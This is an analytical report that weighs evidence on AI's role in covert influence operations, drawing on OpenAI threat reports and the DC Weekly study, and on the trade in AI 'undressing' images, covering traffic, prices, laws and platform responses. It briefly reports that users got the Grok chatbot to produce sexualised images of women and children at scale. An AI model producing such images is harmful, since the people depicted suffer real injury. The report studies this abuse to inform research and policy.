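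The first results were reassuring. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated none higher than Two on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures impact. Their operators produced more text with fewer language mistakes, and some replied to their own posts to make them look popular. They also made mistakes, such as publishing the model's refusals to help them.

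By then Nimmo was OpenAI's principal threat investigator. In a 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, objected that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and "has certain incentives to downplay the impact." Nimmo answered that he used a scale he had developed before he joined. A fixed scale makes it harder to fudge a rating, but it doesn't determine which cases a company looks for or publishes, and Nimmo had only a handful of full-time colleagues to look for them.

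Linvill was talking about Nimmo, but Stubbs later took a job at OpenAI with the same incentive. There is some evidence that his opinion didn't come from OpenAI, because he was already describing AI as a source of cheap and flawed content at Graphika, which had the opposite commercial incentive. His emphasis did change, though. On PBS he warned of a world in which nobody could tell true from false, and at OpenAI he talked a lot about ChatGPT as a safety tool.

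OpenAI's 2026 reports are less reassuring. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that published an index of national sovereignty flattering to Russia. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. It also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another text referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site. OpenAI put the operation at the bottom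 of Category Three.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that did break out. The company called the Russian one Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the persona through which its operators ran a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also spread forgeries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government denied it, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. OpenAI rated the operation Five, the first time it had given that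 rating.

The operators claimed many successes in their own reports, but OpenAI warned that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The officials' denials are better evidence because anyone can check them, but they prove only that officials were worried enough to respond.

AI played a modest part. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and the centre's employees seem to have produced most of its research themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT for forged documents and audio scripts, the kind of material that drew the denials, but a competent forger could write a short script without help. OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", which is close to Stubbs's view of scams.

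The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, comes close to a controlled comparison. Its operators used the same tool to polish articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, which they pitched to editors under seven invented names, and to generate batches of social media comments. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The comments got little response. The articles did better because the editors who accepted them already had readers. OpenAI rated the articles Four and the comments Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

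But AI may have helped the operators get past those editors. Linvill told NPR that it made their language read as authentic "to the point where it was being published by legitimate outlets". Impersonating a journalist isn't new, but it used to require someone who could write like one. In 2020 the operators of Peace Data had to recruit and pay real freelancers to get that kind of English.

OpenAI published a Five, which counts against the simplest version of Linvill's objection. But a company could still play down its product's role by admitting that an operation worked and crediting older methods. Outsiders can't fully check this, because only OpenAI can see what the operators typed.

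### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly is a better test of AI's effect because its operators started using AI partway through the operation. Wack and colleagues, who include Linvill, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. After that, they had a language model rewrite them. The date is fairly certain because one of the first rewritten articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained notes about the model's instructions, including an instruction to favour Republicans and Trump. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, probably to help choose which to use.

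The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers based that earlier level on the site's busier months, leaving out a slow period just before the switch that would have made the increase look bigger.

They also argue that the site covered a wider range of topics. For each article they calculated the entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the article that a statistical model assigns to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as topics mix. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is good evidence that individual articles became more mixed, but weaker evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics, since a hundred single-topic articles on a hundred subjects would still average zero. The change in sources is more convincing. With AI the operators could translate Russian state media and give a partisan slant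 to stories from more mainstream outlets.

To see whether quality suffered, the researchers drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Participants read an article, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but neither this difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant.

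The operators more than doubled their output without any measurable loss of persuasiveness, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring Stubbs's claim. The evidence comes from only one website, though, and the researchers concede that other things may have changed there at the same time. The survey was also too small to rule out a modest rise or fall in persuasiveness.

An earlier American experiment had a similar result. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles written by GPT-3, and found that the AI could write persuasive propaganda too. GPT-3 is several generations old. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a 2026 review, says that early experiments cast doubt on whether AI gained much by tailoring messages to individuals, but that more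 recent findings on persuasion are stronger. "No worse than before" may therefore be an outdated description of what AI can write.

### Why persuasive articles can fail

In an experiment, researchers pay people to read a whole article and question them about it straight away. Outside an experiment, someone has to come across the article, choose it over everything else on the screen and still believe it after talking to friends who don't. Writing 2.4 times as many articles doesn't help if nobody opens them. Even if a Wolf News video had persuaded one viewer in ten, which would be extraordinary, it would have convinced at most thirty people.

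Reaching a large audience doesn't guarantee persuading it either. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI and elections were overblown, drawing largely on research about political campaigns, which can buy large audiences. One study they cite showed more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. Another combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and its best estimate of the effect on whom Americans chose in general elections was zero. People already have party loyalties and opinions, and they usually change them only slightly when they read something new.

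This is a strong argument against expecting a few AI-written posts to swing a national election, but a weaker one against expecting other kinds of harm. *Don't Panic (Yet)* covers elections in democracies, mainly those of 2023 and 2024, so it offers little evidence about the effect of a rumour that a city is about to lose its water. The advertisements in those studies also could not reply to people, whereas a chatbot can.

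### The operations nobody has caught

Investigators tend to catch careless operators first, as with Spamouflage, and AI may be making that bias worse. Better models remove the clumsy English and badly made pictures that analysts have relied on to spot these operations, so the best AI propaganda could improve a great deal without appearing in their reports.

AI companies have a different blind spot, since they can read what users ask for, but only on their own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later edited suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases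 are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This selection would tend to make public reports look more alarming than the average case, while the failure to catch skilled operators makes them look less alarming, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, give some idea of what a more capable operation might look like. The company claimed to use AI to collect data on people, build profiles of them and write messages tailored to each one. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, warned that generative AI was making it far easier for China to produce believable and engaging content, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy described. The company may have been exaggerating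 to attract customers, but individually tailored messages would also be very hard for outside researchers to spot.

Dark Clark is firmer evidence that important operations escape notice. Fact-checkers and governments had been rebutting its stories for months, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that nobody had previously attributed those campaigns to Russia. OpenAI made the connection largely because the operators used ChatGPT to write to their bosses.

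## Measuring the trade in AI "undressing" images

A fake nude of a real person can do serious harm if a single classmate or colleague sees it, so the maker doesn't need an audience of thousands. Cheap production therefore matters more here than in propaganda, where a video has no effect until somebody watches it.

An AI "undressing" image is synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII), intimate imagery made with AI from pictures of a real person who has not agreed to it. Nudify services are websites, apps or chat bots that sell this imagery. The customer uploads an ordinary photo and receives a picture in which the person appears naked, or sometimes a sexual video. Most victims are women and girls.

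The subject overlaps with Graphika's other work. Sellers of synthetic NCII advertise through networks of fake accounts, which the company already knew how to find. It also sells warnings about AI in general, and its *Explicit AI Deepfakes* promotes a product called the Generative AI Harms Feed. This time, its analysts mostly counted visitors and links and recorded prices, rather than trying to unmask one operator.

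### Graphika's count in 2023

*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), the first of these studies, came out in December 2023 and described how synthetic NCII had grown from custom work on niche forums into an automated online business. The websites of 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors that September, according to estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb. Fifty-two groups on the messaging app Telegram, which people used to reach such services, had at least 1 million users.

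Lakatos also counted posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to these sites and groups. There were 1,280 in 2022 and more than 32,100 in 2023 to date, about 25 times as many (an increase of about 2,408 percent).

The starting number was small, which makes any percentage increase look large. All 34 websites were active in September 2023, and some may barely have existed the year before. A service that did well in 2022 and then closed would not be on the list, so the count probably exaggerates the growth of the whole trade. Many of the links came from accounts that looked automated, so they are better evidence of how heavily the sellers advertised than of how much they sold.

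The visitor figure is also easy to misread. Murphy (2023), in *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, restated it as "24 million people", but someone who visited three of the sites could be counted three times. The figure also can't be converted into a number of images or victims, because some visitors will have left without making any images, while others may have made hundreds.

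Graphika later told the Financial Times that AI "undressing" sites had more than 32 million visits in one September. This figure counts visits, while the earlier one counted visitors, so comparing them doesn't show that traffic rose by a third. If about one in three visitors came back once, the same number of visitors as before would account for 32 million visits.

### Open models and free trials

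Lakatos thought the growth came mainly from open-source diffusion models becoming better and easier to get. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, and it can also repaint part of an existing photo. Anyone can download an open-source model and run it without the developer seeing or refusing their requests. Customers could do this themselves, but it takes time and sometimes money, so the sellers do it for them.

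The services charge much as mobile games do. New users typically get a few free pictures and then have to buy credits. In 2023 prices ran from $1.99 for one credit to $299 for a package that let other software use the service directly. Customers also earned credits when someone used their referral link, which gave them a reason to advertise. Such advertising still happens. *It Takes a Forum*, a 2026 study of six Reddit forums about AI-generated sexual content, found that 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned at least one commercial nudify app.

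Decent evidence supports the explanation, though most of it is circumstantial. The growth followed the release of several open models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that earlier face-swap tools had required considerable technical skill. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to imitate real people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. More directly, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that at least two large nudify sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

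Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that an undressing program from 2019 already had more than 95,000 users. So there was demand before the new models arrived, and free trials and referral schemes must have helped to spread the practice. This kind of abuse also doesn't depend on open models. In December 2025, users of X got Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs itself, to produce sexualised pictures of women and children. One researcher counted about 6,700 an hour over a 24-hour period.

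### Is it an old process amplified?

Stubbs told the Financial Times that AI is "all about amplifying existing processes", and he takes much the same view of scams and propaganda. Faked sexual pictures have a long history. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces them back to darkroom composites, and people were using Photoshop to make them well before diffusion models.

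His phrase fits the production of the pictures better than the market for them. People who wanted a convincing fake used to need technical skill or had to commission one through a forum, and the best-known targets were celebrities. Now a teenager can try a free service on a photo of a classmate. Many teenagers who do this would never have commissioned a fake from a stranger, so AI hasn't sped up something they were already doing. In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, dates the wave of school cases to 2023, when girls in at least nine countries found that male classmates had made fake nudes of them. It attributes the change to AI models that needed only one photo and no technical skill.

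"Amplifying" is still a fair word if it includes bringing in new people. But it shouldn't reassure anyone, because the cost and difficulty of making the pictures had been one of the main limits on the abuse.

### Fake accounts with something to sell

Graphika returned to the subject in March 2026, after Stubbs had left. Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, examined how the services advertise. About 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or otherwise fake, had posted more than 74,000 times in eleven months to promote one service, an average of fewer than two posts per account. Patane looked at the ten busiest accounts in one week and found that their posts got little or no engagement.

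Spamouflage got a similar response, but a seller, like a scammer, can profit from a few customers. Promotional posts also occasionally do well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found one on X with more than 33,500 engagements.

Patane also found four networks of Facebook pages that ran paid advertisements for nudify services. One network advertised four services, which suggests it may have been working for hire. Some pages used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, as the editors of Peace Data had in 2020.

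Revenue is harder to measure. One prominent service claimed that its affiliates, who earn a share of the sales they bring in, had made $2.6 million. Graphika could not verify this, and the service had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to recruit more affiliates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says that what appears to be the same scheme pays affiliates up to 40 percent of revenue. If both numbers are true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

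The best-known estimate of the wider trade comes from *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis's study of 85 websites for Indicator. According to Ding and colleagues, the study put the trade's value at more than $36 million. Lakatos, the lead author, also wrote Graphika's 2023 report, so the study isn't an entirely independent check.

### Has the trade grown since 2023?

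Several groups have measured traffic to "undressing" sites since Graphika's first report. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue covered 31 sites in an earlier count, described in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, and 181 in its 2026 study.

| Source | Period | Sites | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | September 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
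| 404 Media | Published October 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits a month |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | Over 38 million visits |

The figures in the last column are not all directly comparable, so they can't establish steady growth. The list of 181 sites includes face-swap and photo-editing tools that people also use for other things, so its 40.1 million visitors can't be compared directly with Graphika's 24 million. The two October counts of ten sites look more comparable, and they suggest that traffic almost quadrupled in a year, though the ten sites may not be the same ones. Lakatos, Mantzarlis and the institute all used Similarweb's estimates, so any consistent error in those would affect all three. The trade has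 clearly survived and has probably grown, but it is hard to say by how much.

The traffic studies do not show that the sites work. Graphika did not test the services it described, and Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found that some advertisements appeared to lead to services that never delivered the promised pictures. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude without payment.

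Surveys give a more direct estimate of the number of victims. In a survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, six percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. In a Spanish survey by Save the Children, cited by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, one in five young people said it had happened to them while they were minors. The results may differ because of the questions or the ages of the people asked. Both surveys will also miss victims who never found out about the images.

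### What laws and platforms have achieved

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with the sharing of intimate images. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that since May 2026 platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and that victims can report platforms that don't. Ding and colleagues object that this leaves "undressing" services free to make more images while victims have to find and report them.

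Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for an early effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill in the spring of 2025, and a large deepfake pornography site closed within about a week. The researchers compared AI and faked material on three other forums with other pornography on the same forums to estimate what people would have posted without these events. Activity rose above the estimate on all three. This is good evidence that users weren't frightened off, but the data end in September 2025, months before the removal rule took effect. Better AI tools could also have increased the fakes without affecting the other pornography, and on one forum the rise began before either event.

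Suing the sellers has closed some sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 sites in August 2024, and ten have shut down, according to Ding and colleagues. Other sites still have many customers.

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April, also criminalises supplying the tools. It is too early to judge that law, but an older rule has had little effect on nudify sites. Pornography sites have had to check visitors' ages since July 2025, yet only two of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain in April 2026 did so.

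Minnesota allowed fines against companies whose technology lets users make nude images of real people, and xAI sued. A federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case went on (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), but an appeals court temporarily blocked it in October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). Masnick (2026), a technology writer who condemns the apps, also objected to the law, arguing that it was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

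Platforms' own rules have had mixed results. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for nudify services, but Indicator found more than 25,000 such ads that year and at least 4,431 more after December 4. Apple and Google removed many apps in 2026, and by June the institute's searches found no openly advertised ones. In October, though, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) identified 135 apps that could nudify images and were available to test accounts for a 13-year-old boy. Apple tightened its rules three days after the group asked for comment, and Google suspended apps. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, but they include general photo and video tools, so most downloads were probably unrelated to undressing images.

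The clearest improvement came when xAI restricted Grok in January 2026. The institute found that Grok seemed to have stopped producing the pictures. It also found that requests to change women's appearance fell to about 15,000 in March, from a total of more than 428,000 over five months, though fading publicity may explain some of the drop. xAI could change what Grok produced because it controls the model, but no company can do that for an open model that people have already downloaded.

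The European Union's ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy.

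One day is too short to judge the law, but it may be hard to enforce. Many of the sites ask users to tick a box saying they have consent, and a test with an invented woman can't show whether a site would stop someone from undressing a real one. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process uploads, or test the sites with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.
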